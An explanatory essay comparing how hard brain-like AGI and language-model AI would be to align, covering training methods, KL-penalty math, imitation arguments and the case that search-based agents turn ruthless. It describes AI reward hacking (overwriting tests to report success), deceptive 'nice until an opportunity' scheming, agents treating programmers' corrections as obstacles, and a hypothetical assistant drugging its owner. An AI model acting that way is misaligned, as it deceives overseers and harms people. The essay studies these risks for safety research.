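# Comparing the alignment difficulty of brain-like AGI and language-model-based AI

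## What brain-like AGI and language models are, and what it means for one to be harder to align

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do the full range of human mental work, including running long projects and making scientific discoveries. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of AGI that would learn and plan by the methods the human brain uses. Language-model-based AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, already exists and starts with a network that has learned to predict human text. Aligning an AI means getting its motivations to match what its designers intended. Researchers disagree about whether brain-like AGI or language-model-based AI would be harder to align. The answer matters because developers have worked out many of their current safety methods on language models, and those methods might fail on a different kind of AI.

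Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has written the most about this comparison and thinks brain-like AGI would be much harder to align. Others think a brain-like design would be easier to steer, or that the two would be about equally dangerous. The arguments on all sides depend on where each kind of AI gets its behaviour, so this section starts with how each is trained.

### How developers train a language model

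Training starts with pretraining, in which the network reads an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It learns from the token that did come next. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the objective as maximising the sum of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given all the tokens before it. Suppose the text runs "she put the kettle on the stove" and the network gave "stove" a probability of 0.2, whose logarithm is about −1.6. Training adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make "stove" likelier in that context. At a probability of 0.5, the logarithm would be about −0.7. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as taking weeks or months and covering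 billions or trillions of examples. The result is a base model, which knows a great deal and writes fluently, but continues text and does not yet work as an assistant.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, often written by people for the purpose, and train the network to predict those answers, using the same mathematics as in pretraining. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), this stage adds little raw ability and mostly brings out and formats what the base model already has. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitative learning, because they make the system output what it predicts a human would output. However, developers now often fine-tune a model on the answers of a stronger model, a practice known as distillation, and Bengio and colleagues mention projects that needed as few as 1,000 such examples. A model trained this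 way imitates people only indirectly, through the stronger model's answers.

The remaining stages use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The model writes its own answers rather than copying a given text. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise E[R(x)], the average reward R over the texts x that the model produces. The source of R varies.

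In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward R comes from human approval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this procedure is useful because politeness, harmlessness and tone are hard to specify as a single correct response for the model to copy. People can still tell which of two replies they prefer.

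Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the comparisons but has another language model make them. This scales far better than hiring raters, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may pick up the judging model's biases.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on code or checking a final number against the correct one. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model Mellum 2 was trained with RLVR instead of RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the training set. This avoided the need for a learned reward model and the noise it introduces. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, says that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

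Developers move back and forth between these stages, testing as they go. The order still matters for the alignment debate because the training signal changes between stages. In pretraining, a model does well by matching what somebody wrote, whereas under RLVR, an answer that no human would write gets full reward if it passes the check.

### How a brain-like AGI would work

People and societies invented language, science and technology from scratch, an ability that *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes to the brain's algorithms. Brain-like AGI is AI that would do the same things with the same algorithms, whether engineers copy them from neuroscience or discover them independently. The term does not refer to a scan of someone's brain, chips that mimic spiking neurons, or a computer simulation of evolution. A brain-like AGI also need not have human drives.

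That last point is easier to understand given how Byrnes divides up the brain. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of a long online series, Byrnes argues that the cortex learns more or less from scratch during a lifetime. On this account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply an inborn reward function, a fixed rule that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that gives rise to social drives such as compassion. The source code of an AGI built on the same plan would have a place for a reward function, and the programmers could put any function they liked there.

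The learning-from-scratch picture is contested. Byrnes thinks that many computational neuroscientists would accept it and that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker would reject it. If the critics are right, human ability depends more on inborn structure than the picture implies, and a general learning algorithm with a reward function might not reproduce that ability.

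In machine learning terms, the design is actor-critic model-based RL. "Model-based" means the agent plans with a learned model of the world. "Actor-critic" means one part of the agent, the actor, picks what to do, while another, the critic or value function, estimates how much reward will follow.

An office robot that fetches coffee illustrates how the parts work together. Its programmers have written a reward function that gives 10 points when a sensor on the desk registers the weight of a full cup and subtracts 20 points when anyone presses a complaint button. The robot has delivered one cup so far, more or less by luck. From that delivery, its value function has learned to rate "holding a full cup" at 5, but it still rates "standing in the corridor", where the robot is now, at 0.

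1. The world model predicts what would follow from different actions. Going to the machine leads to holding a full cup, and staying put leads to more corridor.
2. The planner proposes candidate plans: go to the machine, or wait.
3. The value function scores where each plan leads, 5 for the machine and 0 for waiting.
4. The agent acts on the better plan and fills a cup.
5. The reward function responds. Nothing has reached the desk yet, so the reward for this step is 0.
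6. The value function updates. The corridor turned out to lead somewhere good, so its rating should go up.

How far up depends on the update rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ the situation it has reached, V the value function's rating and r the reward on the way. The discount γ makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. The expression in square brackets is the surprise, the gap between the old rating and what the agent now has reason to expect, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close at once. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the corridor's new rating is 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25. The robot then carries the cup to the desk and earns its 10 points. The episode ends there, with no further reward to come, so "holding a full cup" rises to 5 + 0.5 × [10 + 0 − 5] = 7.5. Further deliveries continue the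 pattern:

| After delivery | Rating of "standing in the corridor" | Rating of "holding a full cup" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| very many | close to 9 | close to 10 |

Through temporal-difference learning, the robot comes to value the steps that make a delivery possible, as well as the delivery itself. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, calls this method the idea most central and novel to reinforcement learning. Its distinctive feature is that it corrects one estimate using another, without waiting for the final outcome. For alignment, it matters that the robot uses its value function to pick a plan, and that the reward function applies only afterwards.

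In Byrnes's proposal, the value function scores thoughts, which can include plans to cross a corridor or to found a company. No such system exists. Byrnes calls it a "yet-to-be-invented" member of the actor-critic family and expects its safety profile to be more like MuZero's than a language model's, though not exactly like either.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play three board games and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. Its network has three parts. One turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward for an imagined move, and the third estimates the value of a state and suggests promising moves. MuZero runs 800 simulations with this learned model before each move in a board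 game, and 50 in Atari. Its Atari training uses a longer version of the rule above, which adds up several actual rewards before using an estimate for the rest. At Go, chess and shogi it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. These results come from games, where the score is clear and losing a match does no harm. A brain-like AGI would have to learn a model and plan with it in the open world, over months, while it went on learning, and the main evidence that any algorithm can do that is the brain.

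Byrnes points out that MuZero would act at random forever if its reward function always returned zero. A pretrained language model writes like a person without having been trained on any reward of this kind. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour through its reward function, whereas RL on a language model starts from behaviour the model already has.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

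Specification gaming happens when the reward function rewards something the programmers did not want. For example, the coffee robot would be gaming its specification if it put a stone of the right weight on the desk sensor and collected 10 points.

Goal misgeneralization happens when the value function's learned ratings of plans matched the reward function in training but differ from it in a new situation. For example, since a full cup has always been worth nearly 10, the robot takes one from a colleague's desk. It receives the reward of minus 20 only after the colleague presses the button.

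Many writers call these outer and inner misalignment. Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), warns that these terms can mean different things in different places, because they began in a 2019 paper about a somewhat different setup, in which an evolution-like search produces the whole agent.

Specification gaming has a long history. A program playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners got a high score by driving in circles instead of following the course. Another avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. Language models trained with RL can fail in the same way. For example, a model can write code that passes its tests by replacing them with a line that reports success, and Verma describes a training run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

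Goal misgeneralization is harder to detect as it happens, and its importance depends on how the agent learns. If the robot keeps updating, the complaint lowers its rating of other people's cups, which corrects the mistake. Byrnes therefore expects goal misgeneralization to matter in two circumstances. The first is an irreversible action, such as an AI rewriting its own reward function. The second is an option the agent deliberately avoids, as a person might avoid an addictive drug, so it never gets the feedback that would correct it.

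The definition also fits language models less well. A language model does not normally consult a separate value function when it answers a question, and GRPO, a popular RL method for language models, uses no critic even in training. Whatever goals the model has acquired lie somewhere in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Goal misgeneralization in a language model therefore has to mean that its dispositions no longer match what the reward favors in new situations, and the mismatch can't be traced to a single component. The brain-like design at least has such a component, the critic. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), an introduction by another writer who uses the same loop, treats alignment as mainly a matter of getting the critic to give high ratings to outcomes people like and low ratings to outcomes they don't.

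### What "harder to align" means

Byrnes defines the technical alignment problem as building an AGI that really has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. An AI that wants only to design a better solar cell is aligned if its designers intended that. The definition is useful for comparing designs because it does not require first settling what an AI ought to want. But it does not cover what would make one design harder to align than another, and people who argue about difficulty often mean different things by it.

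One measure of alignment difficulty is how bad the outcome would be by default, if competent developers built the system by the ordinary methods for its type, without a breakthrough in safety. They might get an assistant that flatters its users, or an agent that schemes, behaving well so that it can pursue hidden goals later.

Alignment difficulty also depends on whether a known method fixes the problem, and much depends on whether anyone can check that the method works. *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a "distributional leap" from the situations in which an AI trains to the situations in which it could take over. A method that looks sound in training still has to work after that leap, and nobody can safely test this in advance.

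The difficulty of alignment also depends on how much capability an AI loses when it is made safe, which researchers call the alignment tax. Developers may not use a method that makes an AI safe but much less capable, because a less careful competitor will skip it.

A design can do badly on one of these measures and well on another. A pressure cooker without a valve is dangerous by default, but the fix is well known and cheap. Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI does badly on all three measures, because it would scheme by default, no one has yet invented a method that would prevent this, and the alignment tax would be high even after the designers had compromised on the goal. Byrnes grants that language models up to 2025 seem nice on the whole. On the alignment tax, Byrnes has an imaginary opponent argue that the penalty in RLHF for drifting from the pretrained model is an alignment "subsidy",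 because it keeps the model capable as well as cooperative. Byrnes replies that the same restraint would stop a brain-like AGI from becoming capable in the first place. A critic could resist the overall conclusion by rejecting only part of this argument, for instance by showing that a fix with a low alignment tax exists, even if the default outcome is bad.

Developers can still switch off and retrain the language models that people have observed, whereas the brain-like AGI in these arguments is usually superhuman. Comparing the two therefore mixes differences in design with differences in power, and power alone might account for most of the difference in danger.

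As Byrnes describes it, engineers debug an agent by training it and watching what it does. If they dislike the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. If a boat spins in circles, for example, they add waypoints. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for quite a while, even for brain-like systems, but will fail badly once an agent plans well enough to treat the programmers' next edit as an obstacle to get around. This reasoning isn't specific to brain-like systems, so a weak brain-like agent could look easy to align while a superhuman language model with its own goals could be impossible to correct.

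A fair test therefore compares the two at equal capability. Byrnes makes such a comparison, alongside others with today's chatbots. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that a language model could reach superintelligence only through far more selection for competence, with far less influence from human text, and that this would be very bad. It argues that brain-like AGI would be even worse because it would have no human text to imitate. Only this second claim is about design, and it has the least direct evidence, since nobody has observed a generally superhuman system of either kind.

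The two kinds of AI may not be able to reach equal capability. Byrnes holds that the imitative learning that makes language models safer also prevents them from figuring things out far beyond what humans already know, as human societies do. If so, the choice at the highest levels of capability is between a safer AI and a more capable but more dangerous one. This is a forecast, and language models have advanced a long way since Byrnes set out the case in 2025, so any such limit must be higher than it appeared from that year's models.

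## The view that imitating people gives language models a safer start

A language model learns from a huge amount of human writing, and most people are not schemers. Optimists argue that this gives the model a safer start than an AI that must learn everything from reward, because it picks up human habits and norms along with skills. Much of the best case for this view comes from Byrnes, who is pessimistic about AI overall.

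### How observing a word becomes producing it

Pretraining on the sentence "I broke your cup, I'm so sorry" makes a network more likely to predict "sorry" after "I'm so". Since a language model writes by sampling from its own predictions, it also becomes more likely to write "sorry" there. *Foom & Doom 2* calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". The change requires no reward for apologising, and the network never decides whether to apologise.

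Byrnes argues that people learn from each other differently than language models learn from people. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence; Byrnes, 2026) points out that predicting another person's words involves expecting sounds, while speaking involves sending commands to one's own larynx. The brain has no simple way to turn one into the other. People imitate each other only when they want to, and Byrnes attributes that desire to the brain's reward function. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, and lose interest if someone they despise does it.

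Byrnes acknowledges that the wish to imitate may be unconscious, which makes this claim about people hard to test with everyday examples. The claim about language models is better supported because it follows from how developers train them and how they generate text.

If this view is right, a model's kind behaviour is evidence of kind motives. When someone helps a colleague carry boxes, onlookers rarely suspect that it is the first step of a plot, and they are usually right. A pretrained model learns its kind replies from people like that, and it tends to pick up the desires and habits behind them too. Byrnes therefore thinks it reasonable to interpret kindness in the language models of 2025 much as we would in a person.

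The alignment researcher Quintin Pope made a related argument in 2023, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that uses contraception. Pope answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them value it. Evolution could shape the genome, which sets up a person's learning, but not the values the person then learns. Pope argued that training, by contrast, acts directly on a model's values and thinking, and that the training text is full of people acting on human values.

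Pope applied the same reasoning to one of Yudkowsky's test cases, getting an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the cellular level without destroying the world. Almost nobody has written about doing this, but people have written a great deal about treating each other decently, so Pope expected decency to be the easier goal to instil. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%.

This is a good reason to expect a model to know what people value, but an AI could know that and not care. The gap between knowing and caring hardly arises in pretraining, because the model does whatever it predicts people would do. It can appear later, when developers start to reward results. Pope also saw less difference between brains and language models than Byrnes does, describing both as systems that learn mostly by prediction, with a little RL. If Pope is right about brains, a brain-like AGI trained on human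 data might get some of the same head start.

### What RLHF adds

People can be rude, confused and unhelpful, and so can a pretrained model. RLHF makes the helpful behaviour more common, and one purpose of its penalty for drifting from the starting model, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to preserve desirable behaviour. With the penalty included, training maximises

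E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a text, r(y) is its reward, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the model before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the texts that π writes. It is large when π often writes things that π_ref almost never would have. β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the ideal solution is a model that writes only the highest-scoring text, over and over. With the penalty, the ideal solution is

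π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. At the maximum, the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y) must be zero, once a multiplier λ has been added to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

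Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the solution. Korbak and colleagues interpret this solution as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

For alignment, the useful consequence concerns the ratio between two behaviours. Dividing the solution for a by the solution for b removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp([r(a) − r(b)]/β)

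If a and b earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and training doesn't change the ratio, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat this as a defect, because a model that can produce two correct solutions to a problem will still rarely produce the less likely one. The same property is more welcome when the less likely behaviour is treachery, because training doesn't make treachery more likely relative to an equally rewarded alternative.

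Byrnes makes the argument with pie charts that divide a model's behaviour into three kinds. It can be unhelpful, nice throughout, or nice until an opportunity for betrayal arises. Suppose that pretraining leaves these at 60%, 38% and 2%, that unhelpful behaviour earns a reward of 0, and that both kinds of niceness earn 1, because the raters cannot tell them apart. With β = 0.5, RLHF multiplies the weight of each nice behaviour by e², about 7.4. The three weights become 0.60, 2.81 and 0.15, and dividing by their total gives the new shares:

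| Behaviour | Reward | Before RLHF | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 0 | 60% | 17% | 1% |
| Nice throughout | 1 | 38% | 79% | 94% |
| Nice until an opportunity arises | 1 | 2% | 4% | 5% |

Lasting niceness outnumbers treacherous niceness by 19 to 1 in every column. RLHF has made the model far more helpful, but it hasn't changed this ratio, so a nice reply is no better evidence of good intentions than before. The treacherous share has also more than doubled. All the reassurance therefore comes from the ratio set by pretraining. Byrnes thinks the real ratio is favourable because niceness in internet text seldom turns into callous backstabbing when circumstances change. That is a judgement about people, and Byrnes calls the pie charts oversimplified.

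Applying the formula here also requires treating the pretrained model as a mixture of characters, some trustworthy and some not. This is because the formula assigns probabilities to texts, and the two kinds of niceness produce the same texts until the opportunity comes. Under this assumption, a nice reply is equally good evidence for either kind of nice character, so rewarding it does not change the odds between them. In a real network the characters share weights, and training could shift the odds in ways the formula does not capture.

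Real training can also miss the ideal solution. In toy experiments on eight random base models, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with a KL penalty made nearly all answers valid but destroyed their variety. The trained models were further from the target distribution than other models of the same simple type. A collapse like that could leave either kind of niceness dominant.

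The argument depends most on the rewards being equal. If the reward for treachery is 1.2 instead of 1, then with β = 0.2 the ratio falls from 19:1 to about 7:1. With β = 0.05, it reverses to almost 3:1 in favor of treachery. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a reward gap of 0.1 at a commonly used β of 0.001 changes the ratio by a factor of more than 10⁴³.

Byrnes expects RLVR to create such gaps, because an automatic checker rewards success however the model achieved it. In the last pie chart, the treacherous slice grows for this reason. The advantage of the safer start can therefore shrink, and how much remains depends on how much of a model's behaviour still comes from imitation.

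An optimist can reply that RL on top of human imitation might produce an AI that pursues human-like goals. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made this argument to Byrnes in 2026, but personally expected developers to make such systems ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or lucky. The argument has some force because people invent things and run companies without being ruthless, so pretraining supplies examples of decent ways to succeed, and RL could strengthen those. In terms of the formula, this works if the difference in training reward between decent and ruthless behavior is small compared with β. Byrnes answered that an AI making centuries' worth of discoveries by itself would need some way to select which new ideas to keep, and that this selection would gradually dilute what pretraining had contributed.

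### Whether a very capable imitator would still be safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that pure imitation stays safe even when the imitator is highly advanced. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they did. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would be a terrible and easily spotted imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people, so on this argument better training makes catastrophe less likely.

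Several of the objections Cohen and Hutter answer depend on a planner forming inside the imitator and taking it over. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires choosing what to pay attention to, that whatever makes those choices must have a goal, and that control over humanity helps with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner's choices would only ever have affected the computation around it, which ends once the prediction is made. The planner's simplest model of its own influence would cover only that computation, so it would have no reason to think it could act on the outside world.

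In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more cunning planner that would understand it was in training, imitate people faithfully to avoid being changed, and pursue its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples involved RL agents. They argue that in an imitator, the planner's only useful function during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A component that always approved would work just as well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated where the planner and the imitating part share weights.

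David Krueger raised a different worry, that "accomplish X" is a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue X by any means. Cohen and Hutter respond that even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to guarantee a result, and that an AI clever enough to take over could tell the difference.

These replies are persuasive about a system that only imitates. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude RL agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a real extinction risk, and today's language models are trained with both imitation and RL. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a KL penalty might not keep the RL-trained model close to the safe imitator.

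The argument starts from the fact that a good imitator has to be unsure what people would do in a situation it has never seen. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to some drastic action that no human would really take. On its own, the imitator would take that action about once in 1,000 tries. An RL agent that gains from the action can take it every time, with a KL divergence from the imitator of log 1,000, or about 6.9. With β at 0.5, the penalty is about 3.5, so the agent still scores higher by taking the action if the reward is large enough.

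The paper's main theorem extends this to a whole lifetime of actions. An ideal Bayesian imitator assigns some probability to every computable pattern of behaviour, including "act like a human until some new event happens, then maximise reward". That pattern takes only slightly more code than "act like a human", so the imitator cannot give it a negligible probability before the event. An agent that waits for the event and then follows the pattern incurs a limited total penalty, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

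The ideal imitator in this proof is impossible to build, and the paper says that the systems of its time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. It reports training a language model with RL and a penalty for departing from the base model Mixtral, and describes the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". The paper suggests using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though the version with mathematical guarantees is also too demanding to run.

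### Prediction and imitation

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) disputes that language models imitate people at all. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model predicting the list has to factor each product. Similarly, a scientist records the result of an experiment, while a model has to predict it. Predicting text can therefore require more intelligence than its author had, and Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a system trained this way thought as humans do.

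Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce all their mistakes without being prone to them herself. If the comparison holds, a model's kind words are as poor a guide to its aims as an actress's lines are to hers.

Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 2* that Yudkowsky has human prediction in mind, where a person expects something and then separately decides what to do about it. An actress, for example, has her own reasons for taking a part. A base model makes no separate decision, because its prediction is its output. Pope had made a similar point, that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make those predictions come true.

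Readers of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that its title is about what the models are, while its arguments are about the task they are trained on. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws the same distinction, arguing that humans are predictors too, because they predict their next sensations. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky endorsed the narrower reading that the training task does not guarantee a model will stop at human ability. That reading is correct, but it does not show that a model is only pretending when it behaves well.

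A remaining worry is that a model able to predict human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it might be, but they distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. For example, a model could work out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured without sending any of them. An AI agent with an email account could send them, but if it is only imitating people, it will send roughly what a person would have sent.

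### Villains in the training text

The people in the training text include murderers and con artists, and many of its characters are fictional. Byrnes grants that this makes the text a distorted record of how people behave, and that a model may not generalise from it as a person would. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (Byrnes, 2026) says that imitation can bring in "all the vices of humanity", and gives the jealous and spiteful Bing-Sydney chatbot of 2023 as one example.

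Byrnes still regards imitation as the least frightening stage of training. The model learns the kinds and amount of bad behaviour found in the text, so developers could in principle remove the nasty dialogue before training, although the quantity of text makes this hard. It is also much easier to notice that a chatbot is acting jealous than that it is patiently scheming.

In 2022, Gwern Branwen imagined a worse case, in which a model comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence that destroys humanity, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author of such a story would not know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation would describe the takeover in general terms, as a novelist would, without a working plan. This answer assumes that the model is no more skilled than the author. A model that RL had turned into an expert hacker could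 do much more harm while playing the same villain.

Imitating another AI does not make a model safe either. Byrnes points out that a model fine-tuned on the transcripts of a ruthless RLVR-trained model can become ruthless too, even though its training is mathematically imitation. Developers who train a model on a stronger model's answers may therefore pass on what the stronger model learned from RL as well as what it learned from people.

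## The view that brain-like AGI would be ruthless by default

A brain-like AGI would start without the human habits that a language model gets from pretraining, and *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that it would turn out ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. By this Byrnes means that it would lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so served its goals, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. Byrnes agrees that this is an oddly specific thing to expect of a machine. The argument for it runs as follows:

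1. An AI that can run a company for years or found a new science isn't acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI does what it predicts a skilled person would do, or it wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about.
3. A brain-like AGI does not turn predictions about people into behaviour of its own, which rules out imitation.
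4. Its competence must therefore come from search.
5. Search uses any means that work, except those its objective counts against.
6. Nobody yet knows how to write an objective that reliably counts against deceiving or harming people.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. Almost everything in the universe is harmless, but a harmless object such as a dirt clod can't found a company. Critics have objected to every later step, and the claim that brain-like AGI would be ruthless "by default" depends on the last one.

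### What an agent learns by watching people

The claim that a brain-like AGI wouldn't imitate people depends on the difference between knowing what people do and wanting to do it. *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with a man called Ahmed, standing in a queue for ice cream. An onlooker with no social drives can learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that the queue will get it for him in a few minutes, and that nobody minds him being there. The onlooker also learns that it could join the queue and what would happen if it did.

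All of this teaches the onlooker many facts, which Byrnes calls "is", but it supplies no "ought", so it doesn't make the onlooker want to join. If the onlooker already likes ice cream, it may get in line because it has found a way to get something it wanted. Otherwise it has no more urge to copy Ahmed than a hiker watching a waterfall has to follow the water over the cliff.

Understanding Ahmed's feelings wouldn't change this, since hunters also work out what an animal is thinking. Most people would also react to Ahmed, perhaps by feeling sorry for him if he looked sad. Byrnes attributes such reactions to social drives, and thinks they are so constant that people mistake them for a normal part of understanding somebody.

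The same would apply to an AGI that read everything people have ever written. Its world model would improve enormously, so it could predict which lies people forgive and what a wise friend would advise. But its value function would change only where those predictions were relevant to reward. The AGI could therefore know enough about ethics to pass any exam on the subject and still use that knowledge to manipulate people.

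Byrnes also concludes that an agent without social drives would have no reason to cooperate when cooperating is against its interest, even if it was trained in a world where cooperating is in its interest in 95% of situations. People often assume that such an agent would cooperate in the other 5% too, because a person with a habit of decency probably would.

This step holds for the design as Byrnes defines it, but engineers may build something else. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to *Foom & Doom 2*, expects that if systems like MuZero become prominent again, developers will use language models as components in them. An agent that got its first habits from a language model would start with some imitated behaviour, so the argument would apply to it only in part.

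### How a mild objective becomes a dangerous one

Byrnes calls RL and model-based planning "ruthless-ifiers". Programmers might start with the idea that it is good if the human is happy. A planner that ranks plans by score turns this into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the human would score very well. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

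A hypothetical household AGI scores each plan by the probability that its owner will be happy this evening. Cooking a favourite dinner scores 0.7, inviting a friend over scores 0.8, and slipping a drug into the owner's tea scores 0.99. If one in a million possible plans involves the drug and the AGI thinks of n plans at random, the chance that at least one of them involves the drug is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

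| Plans considered | Chance of finding the drug plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The AGI picks the drug whenever it thinks of it. Testers would see a thoughtful assistant in practically every trial if it considered ten plans, and a poisoner if it considered ten million, even with the same objective. A real planner would find the drug after considering fewer plans, because it searches for high scores instead of choosing plans to consider at random. Ruthless search is fine where the objective leaves nothing important out, and Byrnes is happy for AIs to use it to play chess or design chips.

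Byrnes cites the experience of people who built RL agents and planners in the 2010s, before language models became dominant. Their programs exploited whatever the score left out, like the boat that circled for points instead of racing. This is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about callousness, because the boat program had no information about anyone wanting a race. A brain-like AGI would know that its owner objects to being drugged, so the argument needs the queue example to explain why knowing this wouldn't by itself lower the plan's score.

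One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought a brain-like AGI might still give ruthless plans a lower rating. A planner maximises its own internal rating of a plan, and that rating could come to depend on learned concepts such as promise-keeping or prudence, so the agent would search for plans that keep promises. The commenter also noted that a long search finds plans that rate highly on promise-keeping without keeping any promises, by exploiting mistakes in the world model or in the rating. Agents that work in the real world need some protection against fooling themselves like this, and the commenter hoped that the same protection would keep their social goals intact. That seems likely for mistakes that reduce the agent's reward. But if breaking a promise doesn't reduce its reward, training provides no signal to correct a rating that counts the promise as kept.

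### Why people are not ruthless

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that search brings ruthlessness. On Byrnes's account, they learn from reward and search for ways to get what they want, yet hardly any of them treat their families ruthlessly. Byrnes answers that people are an exception because evolution gave them social drives. A person planning a pleasant evening still searches for good outcomes, but counts someone else's misery as a bad one.

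Another commenter doubted that people are much kinder than their incentives require. Byrnes replied with a story about Alice, a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter Beth. Nobody can reach the house before Beth dies, and nobody else will ever know what happened. Alice could torture Beth out of curiosity, do the dishes, or comfort her. Byrnes predicted that more than 90% of Alices would comfort her. The commenter accepted that people do care about each other, but thought this motive was weak compared with their others, and pointed out that many people decide not to look after their parents.

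Alice's case supports Byrnes's point because one clear example of kindness without incentives is enough to show that the drive exists, but it is weak evidence of how widely that kindness extends. Byrnes agrees that people who aren't sociopaths are often cruel to their enemies, and that a superintelligence could also be cruel to humans without being a sociopath. Giving an AGI human social drives would therefore remove the danger of sociopathy but leave others, including this kind of cruelty.

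Some anecdotes fit the theory that inborn drives, rather than upbringing, make people kind. In the discussion under *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, Byrnes points out that plenty of sociopaths grow up in loving families. *Foom & Doom 2* repeats a story from Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* about psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths empathy and made them better at faking it. Appeals to a psychopath's own interest, especially in staying out of prison, seem to work better. But anecdotes are weak evidence, and a sociopath's brain might differ from other people's in more than its reward function.

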